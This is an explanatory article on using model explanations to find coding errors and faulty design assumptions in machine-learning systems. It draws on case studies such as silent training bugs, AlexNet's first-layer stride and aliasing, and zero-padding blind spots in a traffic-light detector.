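# Using explanations to find incorrect design assumptions and programming mistakes in machine-learning systems

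## Hidden mistakes in machine-learning systems, and how explanations can show them

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends partly on code and partly on numbers called weights. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers usually judge the result by its score on test data, which are examples they kept out of the training. A mistake in the system, such as loading a picture in the wrong layout or making a false assumption about the data, is a fault, and what goes wrong because of it is a failure. A silent failure raises no error message and may barely change the test score, so a model can run and score well despite a fault.

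An explanation method is any procedure that shows what a model's output depends on, or what the numbers inside the model represent. Much of the work on these methods aims to help people understand or trust a model, but the methods can also help find faults. If an explanation shows that a classifier of animal photographs depends on the outermost rows of pixels, something is probably wrong with the classifier, and its builders know roughly where to start looking.

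### Why training hides a fault

A mistake in ordinary software tends to show in the output, because somebody knows what the output should be. If a payroll program mixes up two columns, people get the wrong pay. A learned model can absorb the same mistake. Take a model that predicts the price of a house from its floor area $x_1$ and its age $x_2$:

$$\hat{y} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

If the loading code swaps the columns for area and age, training swaps their weights too, so the predictions are the same. The test score is also unchanged, because the test data went through the same loading code. The predictions become wrong when a different program, perhaps the one that serves the model to customers, supplies the columns in the right order.

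Deep networks, which stack many layers of such weighted sums, can still work despite messier faults, though usually less well. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) quotes a developer whose program had loaded its data with the channels (in a colour image, the red, green and blue values) first in the array instead of last. The developer said, "I actually don't understand how it even ran but it did."

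Wen, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2026), in *Plumbline*, found a mistake of this sort while checking the training of gpt-oss-20b, a language model that OpenAI released for others to adapt. The loading code had swapped the rows and columns of a weight matrix in all 32 of the model's "expert" sub-networks. The matrices are square, so they still passed every shape check. The loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces, started at 17.08 instead of 1.48. It then fell as it does in a healthy run, and the run passed the checks for stable training. Anyone who knew the correct starting loss would have spotted the problem at once, but the downward trend alone would not have revealed it.

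Sometimes the loss looks right too. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug that occurred in 2022 while Hugging Face was training BLOOM-176B, a large language model, on 384 graphics processors. Some layers existed as identical copies on several processors. The bug was in the optimiser, the component that updates the weights. It limited the size of the updates to those layers on the first processor only, so the copies slowly diverged, and nobody noticed for ten days. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model and merged the copies, the loss on test data was 2.74% too high after 2,000 training steps and 4.67% too high after 4,000.

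### Design assumptions and coding errors

A design assumption is a belief the builders relied on when they chose the data, labels, architecture or processing steps. One developer who spoke to Humbatova and colleagues had assumed that a network needed at least four layers in each of its two halves. The code did what the developer intended, but half as many layers turned out to work better.

A coding error makes a program behave, or produce data, in a way its author did not intend. Jiang and colleagues mention a training loop with a missing call to `zero_grad()`. The optimiser works out each update from a gradient, which is a list of derivatives. PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, adds each new gradient to the previous ones until the program clears them. Without the call to `zero_grad()`, updates also include gradients from earlier examples.

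Jiang and colleagues divide faults in users' own code in much the same way, into incorrect implementation and inappropriate design choices. BLOOM had both kinds. The drifting copies came from a coding error. The team had also chosen a 16-bit number format, float16, with which the loss repeatedly exploded. Switching to another format, bfloat16, and limiting the size of updates eased the problem.

Finding coding errors and finding wrong design assumptions require different methods. A careful reader who knows what the author intended can in principle find a coding error by reading the code. That reader will miss a wrong design assumption, because the code matches the intention, and only evidence about the data or the world can show that the intention was mistaken.

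Malformed data and wrong labels can be either coding errors or wrong design assumptions, depending on how they arose. If a script accidentally fills a column with blanks, that is a coding error, even though the damage is in the data. If the blanks came from a supplier and the builders assumed the column was complete, they made a wrong assumption. Similarly, a script that shifts every label by one row contains a coding error, whereas an annotator's mistakes become a design fault when the builders treat the labels as correct. In practice, people often learn that the labels are wrong long before they learn which kind of mistake is responsible.

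### Where faults enter, and how common they are

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, who planted faults in models on purpose to test explanation methods, sort faults by the point at which they get in. Two expressions are enough to mark the places:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} L(X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{train}}; \theta), \qquad y_{\text{test}} = f_{\hat{\theta}}(x_{\text{test}})$$

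The left side shows training, which finds the weights $\theta$ that minimize the loss $L$ on the training inputs $X_{\text{train}}$ and their labels $Y_{\text{train}}$. The right side shows the finished model $f_{\hat{\theta}}$ being applied to a new input.

A fault in the data sits in $X_{\text{train}}$ or $Y_{\text{train}}$. If every bird in the training photographs has blue sky behind it, a classifier can learn to recognise sky. The link between sky and birds is then a spurious correlation: it holds in the training data and breaks where people use the model. A fault in the model or the training code affects $f$, $L$ or the search for $\theta$, and may be anything from a badly chosen number of layers to a bug in the library underneath. (Adebayo and colleagues use a narrower class here, defects in the weights themselves, such as code that resets some of them by accident.)

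After training, new inputs may be preprocessed differently from the training data. Preprocessing turns raw data into model inputs through steps such as resizing pictures and filling in missing values. Part of the model may also be lost when it is deployed. Wen and colleagues found that two software frameworks left out one of the lookup tables of the language model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next when exporting it.

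How common each kind appears to be depends heavily on where one looks. Humbatova and colleagues labelled 1,059 items from GitHub, where programmers keep and discuss code, and from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. They also interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. This gave them 375 instances of 92 types of fault in five groups: the model, its inputs and tensors (the arrays of numbers on which networks operate), training, the use of graphics processors, and calls to the programming library. Training was the largest group. The commonest labels from the two sources hardly overlap:

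| Fault | GitHub and Stack Overflow | Interviews |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong tensor shape | 21 | 5 |
| Wrong shape of input to a layer | 16 | 2 |
| Missing preprocessing | 11 | 22 |
| Wrong use of a library call | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong shape of input to a method | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong preprocessing | 2 | 15 |
| Unsuitable network structure | 1 | 15 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 12 |
| Not enough training data | 0 | 14 |

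A wrong tensor shape often stops the program, and developers ask about it online, whereas wrong labels let the program keep running and rarely came up unless an interviewer asked. In a survey of 21 other developers, 95% had run into problems with training data, and 78% of those said the problems took a lot of effort to find and fix. Wrong tensor shapes had affected 67%, most of whom said they took little effort.

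These figures count reports and do not measure how often faults occur. The study drew on the most viewed questions and the projects with the most recorded issues, and it excluded faults that were not specific to deep learning. It also predates today's large language models. Later researchers have reused its categories more often than they have counted faults again. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts its faults by the same categories, but one of its collections contains 25 classified defects chosen for an experiment, so it does not show how common each type is.

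Jiang and colleagues probably have the best recent count of silent failures, with 88 whose causes are known. User code and the training framework each caused 32% of them, mathematical operations and hardware 12% each, and compilers 8%. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) documented 77 reproducible cases in TensorFlow, Google's library for neural networks. So when a builder sees something odd in an explanation, their own code may be correct and the fault may be several layers down, in software other people wrote.

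### Families of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input, whether a pixel, a word or a column of a table, a score for its contribution to an output. Drawn as a heat map over a picture, the scores form a saliency map. The simplest version, gradient saliency, takes a derivative:

$$M_j(x) = \left| \frac{\partial F_k(x)}{\partial x_j} \right|$$

Here $F_k(x)$ is the model's score for class $k$ on the input $x$, $x_j$ is the value of one pixel, and $M_j(x)$ is that pixel's saliency. A saliency of 3 means a tiny change in the pixel moves the score by about three times as much. The software that trains a network already computes derivatives of this kind for the weights, so producing a saliency map takes little extra work.

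Saliency is a local measure, so it can mislead. If $F(x) = x^2$, the saliency at $x = 0$ is zero, even though the output depends only on $x$. Several refinements are designed to avoid this problem. SmoothGrad averages the derivatives over many copies of the picture with random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up the derivatives along a path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the real picture. LIME and SHAP fit a simple model to the complicated one near a single input and read off the simple model's weights. For tables, permutation importance needs no derivatives. It shuffles one column among the rows and records how much the model's error grows.

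Other models are readable by construction. An additive model has the form

$$g(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

so that each column contributes through a curve $f_j$ of its own, which anyone can plot and inspect. Concept bottleneck models, another design of this type, predict a set of concepts that experts have named and compute the final answer from those. With such models the reader examines the computation itself and needs no after-the-fact approximation of it. The price is a restriction on what the model can compute.

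Another group of explanation methods examines activations, the numbers or lists of numbers that a network computes internally for a given input. In an image network, a filter is a small pattern of weights that slides across the picture, and its activations form a grid, called a feature map, that people can view as a picture. Activations in language models are harder to look at directly, so researchers often pass them through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a much longer list of components, only a few of which can be active at once. Researchers hope that each component stands for one recognisable concept.

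Verbal description uses a language model to put into words what an activation represents. A sentence is easier to read than a list of several thousand numbers, but it is also easier to believe, and a fluent description may include claims that the activation does not support.

### From an odd explanation to a confirmed diagnosis

Between a strange-looking heat map and a repaired system lie four steps:

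1. The explanation shows something unexpected.
2. Somebody locates the fault in the code, the data or the design.
3. Somebody repairs it.
4. A new run shows that the repair removes the failure.

A diagnosis that passes all four steps is confirmed. Many published accounts do not cover every step.

Mindful Modeler's *Use interpretability to improve and debug your ML model*, a newsletter post, describes a case from a forecasting contest. The task was to predict how much water would flow past 26 sites in the western United States between April and July, with forecasts due on a series of dates from January onwards. Later forecasts should be more accurate because more information is available. After the writer added new weather columns, however, the error at most sites rose sharply on the last date. He computed permutation importance for that date alone and found that every weather column had zero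 importance. This led him to discover that his code had introduced missing values into those columns for the last date. The learning software, LightGBM, accepts missing values, so it had reported no error.

The row of zeros alone did not identify the cause. Missing values would explain it, but so would a constant value in each column, or other inputs that had made the weather redundant by July, with some unrelated fault driving up the error. He looked at the data and confirmed that values were missing, which completes the second step. But the post gives no error figures from after the correction, so a reader cannot check how much of the rise in error the missing values caused. The first alarm came from monitoring the error by date, without an explanation method. The writer concedes that he could also have found the fault without one, by monitoring missing values by date, though he adds that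 this is easy to say in hindsight.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, call the general problem underdetermination and illustrate it with translation from English into Spanish, where "the doctor" has to become masculine or feminine. Suppose all doctors in the training text are men and all men are doctors, and researchers find a neuron that makes the translation masculine and is active whenever a doctor appears. The neuron may respond to the profession, in which case the model is biased, or to the person's sex, in which case it may be working correctly. To find out which, the researchers need sentences about women who are doctors or men who are not, and the original text contains none.

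Large programs contain many faults, so a person who searches the code after seeing a strange picture has a fair chance of finding a real fault that has nothing to do with it. This is why the last two steps are needed. The Amazon team tests its own diagnoses by rerunning the failed job with one thing changed.

The effect of a repair also has to be larger than chance variation. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which identical training runs, with the same random seeds, differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points. With that much variation, a one-point improvement after a repair would be weak evidence that the repair worked. The evidence is clearer in one of their own cases, where the optimiser lost its step count whenever training resumed from a saved state. The loss then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, while uninterrupted runs differed among themselves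 by at most 0.02%. If a repair requires retraining the model from scratch, a second model should ideally be retrained with the fault left in, as a control, because retraining alone can make a failure disappear.

### What researchers claim for explanations as a debugging tool

Two position papers from May 2026 discuss whether interpretability research, which tries to explain how models work, is useful outside its own field. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) argues that researchers should judge such work by the decisions it makes possible. It rates work on concreteness (how exactly it specifies an action) and validation (how good the evidence is that the action helps). A confirmed diagnosis would score high on both, while a remark that a method "could help with debugging" scores low. The paper also says that a developer trying to trace a failure needs something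 more specific and easier to understand than a finding that layers 7 and 9 interact.

Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that their success stories are a small fraction of the literature, and that researchers mostly compare explanation methods with one another and seldom with ordinary techniques. In one benchmark that did compare them with ordinary techniques, for steering the behaviour of language models, plain prompting and further training often outperformed the explanation methods. They write that for many lines of research there is not yet decisive evidence of an advantage over the alternatives.

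Lee and colleagues make the stronger claim that explanations could expose the root cause of a failure, whereas a test score shows only that the failure occurred. They require an explanation to be falsifiable, meaning that it predicts what will happen under some intervention and that the prediction could turn out to be wrong. In their view, much current work falls short of this. Changing one internal feature often alters several behaviours at once, or works on only some inputs. In one case they cite, a feature found with conversational text governed a chat model's refusals but did not carry over to ordinary web text.

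They also grade four families of methods on whether the claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none passes all three tests. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, and concept bottleneck models fail on prediction. Maps of attention, the weights with which a language model combines information from different words, fail all three. The grades are their own judgements. The agreement between the two papers is also less independent than it looks, because Isabelle Lee and Fazl Barez co-wrote both.

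If explanations must beat ordinary techniques, then in fault-finding they must beat automated checks, some of which run quickly. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) runs 18 such checks on a single batch of examples, typically in about a second. One check replaces an image in the batch and tests whether the outputs for the other images change, which they should not; it exposed a real bug in a published implementation of GCViT, an image model. On 191 models from families not used in developing the tool, the checks caught 78% of the faults that Gwardys had injected. But such checks could catch only 3 of 28 real bugs reproduced from Stack Overflow, and only 3 of 18 real silent training errors from the collection of Jiang and colleagues.

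The two approaches are more alike than the argument implies. Another of Gwardys's checks computes the gradient of the output with respect to every input feature and raises an alarm when the gradient is zero for a whole batch. This is close to gradient saliency, except that an automatic test replaces a person interpreting the gradients.

TrainCheck, built by Jiang and colleagues, learns rules from training programs known to be correct and flags any run that breaks them. It detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within a single training step. At Amazon, 32 of the 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found were silent, and comparing separate parts of the training with a trusted reference first revealed 29 of them. Both methods need something correct to compare with, either a sound program or an official release. Jiang and colleagues therefore limit TrainCheck to violations of correctness and exclude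 matters such as the choice of training settings. A wrong design assumption may well be present in the reference too, in which case the comparison won't reveal it.

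## Filter size and stride in an early image network

AlexNet was the standard reference for image recognition in 2013. This neural network had won the 2012 ImageNet contest for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per photograph, it missed the right category 16.4% of the time, against about 26% for the runner-up. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined AlexNet's internal workings and concluded that its first layer sampled the picture too coarsely. They changed that layer and a few other things, and the error rate fell.

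### Filters, stride and aliasing

At each stop on its way across the picture, a filter multiplies its weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The stride is the number of pixels it moves between stops. If the picture is $N$ pixels wide, the filter $F$ pixels wide and the stride $S$, the number of stops across the picture is

$$m = \left\lfloor \frac{N - F}{S} \right\rfloor + 1$$

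provided the builders add no border, or padding, around the picture. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11×11 pixels and a stride of 4. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each filter makes 54 stops in each direction. According to a review, *On filter design in deep convolutional neural network* (2024), the designers chose large first filters to balance the number of stops on a large picture, and gave no argument for the sizes in later layers.

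A large stride can cause aliasing, in which a fine pattern looks like a coarser one because the samples are too far apart. If an image has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a filter's response to them also rises and falls every 5 pixels. With a stride of 4, the network records that response at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, which are 0, 4/5, 3/5, 2/5, 1/5 and 0 of the way through a cycle. The stripes therefore seem to repeat every 20 pixels in the feature map. A stride of $S$ avoids aliasing only for patterns that repeat over more than $2S$ pixels, which means more than 8 pixels at a stride of 4 and more than 4 pixels at a stride of 2.

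### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

First-layer filters are easy to inspect because each has one weight per pixel and colour, so it can be shown as a small colour picture. A second-layer filter operates on the first layer's feature maps, so its weights can't be shown this way. To see what the second layer responds to, Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvolutional network, which applies the original network's operations in reverse.

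On the way up, each layer of AlexNet applies its filters and then a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Some layers follow this with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small window. The way back down goes like this:

1. Run a picture through the network, choose one activation, and set all the others in its layer to zero.
2. Reverse the pooling. The network has stored the position of the largest number in each window, so the value goes back to that position and the rest of the window gets zeros. If a window held 3, 8, 1 and 5, the value goes where the 8 was.
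3. Apply the rectifier again, so that only positive values continue.
4. Apply the transposed filters. Each value multiplies a whole filter, the result lands where the filter stood on the way up, and overlapping copies add together.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every layer below, until the result is a picture.

Zeiler and Fergus did this for the nine strongest activations of each feature map they examined, and printed the reconstructions beside the matching pieces of the original photographs. For example, the nine pieces for one feature map in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the map was responding to grass in the background.

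### What they saw and what they changed

Zeiler and Fergus looked directly at AlexNet's first-layer filters and found a mixture of very fine and very coarse patterns, with few in between. In reconstructions from the second layer, they saw aliasing patterns, which they attributed to the first layer's stride of 4. The two observations are consistent, because a filter tuned to fine detail responds to the same patterns that a stride of 4 misrepresents.

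They had no measure of aliasing, however, and judged it by eye. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls subjective interpretation a major limitation of such methods in general, since it usually rests on visual inspection by the method's inventors.

Shrinking the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and reducing the stride from 4 to 2 made the filters more distinct from one another, left fewer of them "dead", and removed the aliasing patterns from the second layer.

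To measure the effect, Zeiler and Fergus first trained their own copy of AlexNet. Its top-5 error (the share of pictures for which all five guesses are wrong) on the 50,000 validation pictures was 18.1%, close to the 18.2% originally reported. The revised network reduced top-5 error to 16.5% and top-1 error (the share for which a single guess is wrong) from 40.5% to 38.4%. Error on the training pictures also fell, from 35.1% to 33.1%.

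A gain of 1.6 points is smaller than the largest differences that Wen and colleagues cite between identical training runs. But the copy of AlexNet came within 0.1 points of the original, which suggests that chance played a small part, and another team later found a similar gain.

The case has all four steps of a confirmed diagnosis, and the new run had a control. Its weakness is that the repair combined several changes. The revised network also had a stride of 2 in its second layer, where AlexNet has 1. Its third, fourth and fifth layers had full connections between feature maps, whereas AlexNet omitted some so that the network could be split across two graphics processors. Zeiler and Fergus also noticed that a few first-layer filters dominated the rest during training, so they rescaled any filter whose weights grew too large. They don't say whether they applied the same rule when training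 their copy of AlexNet.

### Better sampling or more computation

Halving the stride gives the network more stops, and more stops mean more arithmetic. Larger networks were generally more accurate in those years, so the extra computation might explain the gain without any reference to aliasing. He and Sun (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost*, give the cost of the filtering layers as proportional to

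$$\sum_{l} n_{l-1} \, F_l^2 \, n_l \, m_l^2$$

where, for layer $l$, $n_l$ is the number of filters, $F_l$ their width and $m_l$ the width of the feature maps. AlexNet's first layer needs $3 \times 11^2 \times 96 \times 54^2$ multiplications, or about 102 million. The revised layer makes 109 stops in each direction and needs about 168 million. (The number of weights goes down, from 363 per filter to 147. The 2024 review claims that the change of stride increased the parameters, but a filter has the same number of weights at any stride.)

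The computation for the whole network rises much less. The stride of 2 in the second layer brings its feature maps to about 26 positions a side, compared with 27 in AlexNet, so later layers need almost the same amount of computation as before. In *Return of the Devil in the Details*, Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) made the same adjustment in a network modelled on the revised design and explained that it kept the computing time reasonable.

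Two pairs of networks allow a comparison. He and Sun rebuilt AlexNet and the Zeiler–Fergus network and trained both the same way. Chatfield and colleagues trained a fast network, CNN-F, with AlexNet's first-layer filter size and stride, and a medium one, CNN-M, with the revised values. Amounts of computation are relative to He and Sun's best model.

| Network | First layer | Cost of filtering | Top-5 error |
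|---|---|---:|---:|
| AlexNet, rebuilt | 11×11, stride 4 | 1.4 | 16.0% |
| Zeiler–Fergus, rebuilt | 7×7, stride 2 | 1.5 | 14.8% |
| CNN-F | 11×11, stride 4 | 0.9 | 16.7% |
| CNN-M | 7×7, stride 2 | 2.1 | 13.7% |

The second pair is weak evidence, because CNN-M needs more than twice as much computation and has more filters in several layers. The first pair is much better evidence. Training time per batch rose by only 8%, from 0.50 to 0.54 seconds, and the error still fell by 1.2 points, so extra computation probably explains only a small part of the improvement. He and Sun also ignored the split over two processors when they rebuilt AlexNet, so the missing connections cannot explain the difference in error.

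Another of He and Sun's experiments gives similar evidence. They moved the stride in four networks from the pooling layers to the filtering layers that followed, which kept the feature maps fine-grained for one step longer with the same amount of filtering computation. Top-5 error fell in all four, by between 0.3 and 1.0 points. This suggests that coarse sampling is itself harmful, though the experiment did not change the first layer's filters or stride.

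Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, give some reason to doubt that the detail a large stride misses matters much. They trained a near-copy of AlexNet on pictures between 96 and 224 pixels wide, and accuracy rose with width. When they adjusted the first layer's filter size and stride to keep its pooled feature maps the same size for every picture width, they found that most of the gain had come from larger maps in the deeper layers and little from the extra detail. However, larger deep maps can't explain the improvement that Zeiler and Fergus found, because the deeper maps in their network hardly changed in size.

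Neither Zeiler and Fergus nor He and Sun separated the effect of filter size from that of stride. Doing so would require training at least two more networks, one with 11×11 filters at a stride of 2 and one with 7×7 filters at a stride of 4. Without them, the problem could come from the first layer's filter size, its stride, or the stride in the second layer.

### Pictures from an untrained network

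Five years later, in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) tried deconvolution on untrained networks. They set the weights of VGG-16, a deeper image network, to random values, gave it a photograph of a tabby cat, and traced one of its class scores back to the pixels. The resulting image reproduced the photograph in fine detail.

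The stored pooling positions are what make this possible. The largest number in a window usually comes from a place where the filter responded positively, which means that the filter somewhat resembles the patch of picture beneath it. Adding up many filters that each resemble a patch gives back the patch. If $y$ is the patch and $w_1, \dots, w_N$ are random filters whose weights have mean zero and standard deviation $c$, then for large $N$

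$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\;w_i \cdot y > 0} w_i \;\approx\; \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

The parts of the filters that are unrelated to $y$ cancel out, and the parts that point along $y$ add up. When Nie and colleagues removed the pooling from a small random network, deconvolution produced only noise. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) had already noted that deconvolution does not always work well without pooling.

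Training does affect the reconstruction, which was only partial in a trained VGG-16 because the learned filters let some patches through and blocked others. But Nie and colleagues got nearly the same picture whichever class score they started from. When they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby (a fur hat), the gradient saliency map changed a great deal but the deconvolution picture hardly changed. A recognisable reconstruction is therefore poor evidence about why a network chose a class.

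Zeiler and Fergus were instead asking what information survived the first two layers, and partially reconstructing the input is a reasonable way to investigate that. They also tested their reconstructions. When they covered the part of a photograph that appeared in a fifth-layer reconstruction, activity in the corresponding feature map dropped sharply. This is evidence that the reconstructions show the right part of the image, but it is little evidence that they reproduce fine texture accurately, which is where aliasing would appear.

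Transposed filters can also produce regular patterns of their own, as Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, describe. A one-dimensional example from lecture slides by Dhruv Batra shows how. Transposing the filter $(x, y, z)$ at a stride of 2 turns two values $a$ and $b$ into

$$ax,\quad ay,\quad az + bx,\quad by,\quad bz$$

The middle position receives two contributions and the others one each, so a uniform input produces an uneven output. With AlexNet's 11-pixel filters and stride of 4, a pixel away from the edges lies under two or three copies of the filter in each direction, or four to nine copies in the two-dimensional image. With 7-pixel filters and a stride of 2, the range is nine to sixteen. AlexNet's pattern is therefore proportionally more uneven and more widely spaced, regardless of what the network has learned.

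So some of what Zeiler and Fergus took for aliasing in AlexNet may have come from their own method. Repeating the procedure on AlexNet with random weights would show how much. The new network has a lower error either way, so the evidence that the change helped is stronger than the evidence for the reason they gave.

### Later networks with large strides

*OverFeat* (Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues, 2013) soon stated the lesson as a general rule, that a larger stride "is beneficial for speed but will hurt accuracy". The top-5 error was 16.39% for its fast model, which had a stride of 4, and 14.18% for its accurate model, which had a stride of 2 but also nearly twice as many connections.

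Later designs broke the rule and worked well. Vision transformers, introduced in 2020, typically cut a picture into patches of 16×16 pixels and turn each patch into a list of numbers. This is the same computation as a layer of 16×16 filters with a stride of 16. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, starts with 4×4 filters at a stride of 4. Its Tiny version has 96 of these filters, the same number and stride as AlexNet's first layer.

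A large stride need not lose information if there are enough filters. At a stride of 4, there is one filter position for each block of 4×4 pixels. The block contains 48 numbers across three colours, and 96 filters produce 96 numbers at that position. A single feature map may show aliasing even though the full set still contains the detail. *Take it in your stride* (2017) makes a related point with a small network for 28×28-pixel pictures. It rearranges each picture into 16 grids of 7×7, so that the weights of a network with strides can be copied into one without any. When the two kinds were trained separately, the network without strides was more accurate but took longer to train. It also had more capacity to learn, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of stride either.

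So AlexNet's first layer could have kept the detail, but the filters it learned apparently did not keep enough of it. AlexNet also pools right after the first layer, which halves the grid again, whereas ConvNeXt has several layers before it next shrinks the grid. Depth and training methods also changed between 2012 and 2022, and any of these differences may explain why a stride of 4 hurt AlexNet but works well in ConvNeXt. Zeiler and Fergus's repair is good evidence about networks built like AlexNet, but a builder who sees similar patterns in a different design would need to run the comparison again.

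## Padding that left an object detector with blind spots

A stride of 2 also contributed to a later failure, this time together with padding, the border added around a picture or feature map. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021) studied a publicly available traffic-light detector. It found a small but clearly visible light in one frame from a moving car and missed it completely in the next, although the light had moved only slightly up or down in the picture.

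This detector did not recognise objects equally well everywhere in the picture. Builders often assume that an image network will, because each filter applies the same weights at every position. The detector uses the SSD design, which gives each position in a fixed grid a score for each category of object and for "background". To find small objects, it uses 512 feature maps from its eleventh filtering layer to score 45×80 positions.

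### Lines in the averaged feature maps

A single feature map mostly reflects the scene, which makes a systematic flaw hard to see. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged each filter's map over all the test pictures, and averaged the 512 maps for each picture. Cars and buildings blur out because they appear in different places from picture to picture, but anything fixed to the frame remains. The averages contained straight lines that matched nothing in the scenes.

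Next they gave the detector an image with every pixel set to zero and looked at the average map for each layer. The first layer's map was constant, and the second's was constant except for a border one pixel wide. The border grew thicker in later layers, and from the eighth layer on it spread inwards as lines.

The detector used zero padding, which surrounds each feature map with zeros so that the output stays the same size. When the input image is blank (all zeros), the first layer outputs a constant, because each filter adds a fixed number called a bias. Suppose the constant is 2 and a 3×3 filter in the second layer has nine weights of 1. Away from the border, the filter outputs 9 × 2 = 18. At an edge, three of the weights fall on padding, so the output drops to 12. In a corner, five do, so it drops to 8. These lower values form a frame around the map, and the next layer's padding adds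 another.

These lines affected the detector's decisions. Even on the blank picture, a band of positions near the top had a raised score for "background" and a lowered score for "traffic light". If the lines caused the missed lights, the detector should fail when a light falls in that band and recover when the light leaves it, which is the kind of falsifiable prediction that Lee and colleagues ask for. In a road scene with a light in the band, the detector gave the light a score of 7%, far too low to count as a detection. When Alsallakh and colleagues shifted the scene up or down, the score became high. They then made pictures with one light each, at different positions, and the detector failed exactly where the band was.

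### Padding on one side only

The lines also differed between the four borders, which zero padding alone does not explain. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the filters in each layer and found that many of the average filters had more weight on one side than the other. They traced this imbalance to how padding and stride interact.

Suppose a filter 3 pixels wide moves with a stride of 2 across an input 8 pixels wide, with one zero added on each side. If the pixels are at positions 0 to 7, the zeros are at −1 and 8. The filter's windows start at −1, 1, 3 and 5, so the last one covers pixels 5, 6 and 7 and misses the zero at 8. If the input is 9 pixels wide, a fifth window starts at 7 and includes the right-hand zero, which is now at 9.

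In general, let $h_{i-1}$ be the width of the input to layer $i$, $h_i$ the width of its output, $k_i$ the filter width, $s_i$ the stride and $p_i$ the padding on each side. The filter uses the padding on both sides equally if

$$h_{i-1} = s_i\,(h_i - 1) + k_i - 2p_i$$

For the filter above, this becomes $h_{i-1} = 2h_i - 1$, so the input width has to be odd. ResNet, a widely used family of image classifiers, halves the width five times under the same condition, so the picture's width has to be one more than a multiple of 32. The usual width for ImageNet pictures is 224, which fails at every step, whereas 225 passes at every step:

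$$224 \to 112 \to 56 \to 28 \to 14 \to 7$$

$$225 \to 113 \to 57 \to 29 \to 15 \to 8$$

The imbalance grows from layer to layer. In the 8-pixel example, the windows centre on pixels 0, 2, 4 and 6, so the middle of their grid is half a pixel left of the picture's middle. The next layer repeats this error on a grid twice as coarse, which adds a whole pixel, and the three layers after that add 2, 4 and 8, for a total offset of 15.5 pixels. On a 224-pixel picture, the seven final positions centre on pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192, with 31 pixels to the right of the last centre and none to the left of the first. The same happens vertically. On a 225-pixel picture, the last centre falls on the last pixel.

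According to *Mind the Pad*, filters at these layers become lopsided during training because zeros appear too often on their left and top sides. *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks* (Alsallakh, Wang and colleagues, 2021) checked this by averaging the 3×3 patches of input that each layer of a ResNet-50 receives. With 224-pixel pictures, the patches were lopsided at the layers with a stride of 2 or just before them, and the average filters of the stride-2 layers were lopsided in a similar way. Both were symmetric with 225-pixel pictures.

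### Changing the padding and the picture size

Alsallakh and colleagues repaired the detector by switching to mirror padding, which fills the border with a reflection of the nearest pixels. A constant map then stays constant, so no frame forms. They seem to have made this change first in the trained detector, without altering its weights. The detector could then find lights in the former blind spot, and its scores varied little with position.

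Then they retrained the detector with mirror padding and measured its average precision, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of lights found. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough, where overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

| Overlap required | Zero padding | Mirror padding |
|---|---:|---:|
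| 0.20 | 80.24% | 83.20% |
| 0.50 | 49.58% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 3.7% | 8.44% |
| 0.90 | 0.007% | 0.02% |

The paper does not break these gains down by the size of the lights. It also does not make clear whether the zero-padding figures come from the downloaded detector or from a fresh training run, so some of the improvement might be due to retraining. But the blind spot itself seems to have disappeared before any retraining.

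They tested the other repair, changing the image size to satisfy the condition, on ImageNet classifiers. They added one row and one column of constant pixels to each image, on randomly chosen sides, so the larger images contained no extra information.

| Classifier | Accuracy at 224×224 | Accuracy at 225×225 | Gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MobileNet | 68.19% | 68.80% | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.93% | 70.27% | 0.34 |
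| ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 73.72% | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65% | 76.01% | 0.36 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 77.67% | 0.30 |

These gains are small. The paper's appendix gives a different figure for ResNet-50 with 224-pixel pictures and zero padding, 76.15%, and the difference between the two baselines is larger than the gain from the repair. However, all five classifiers improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

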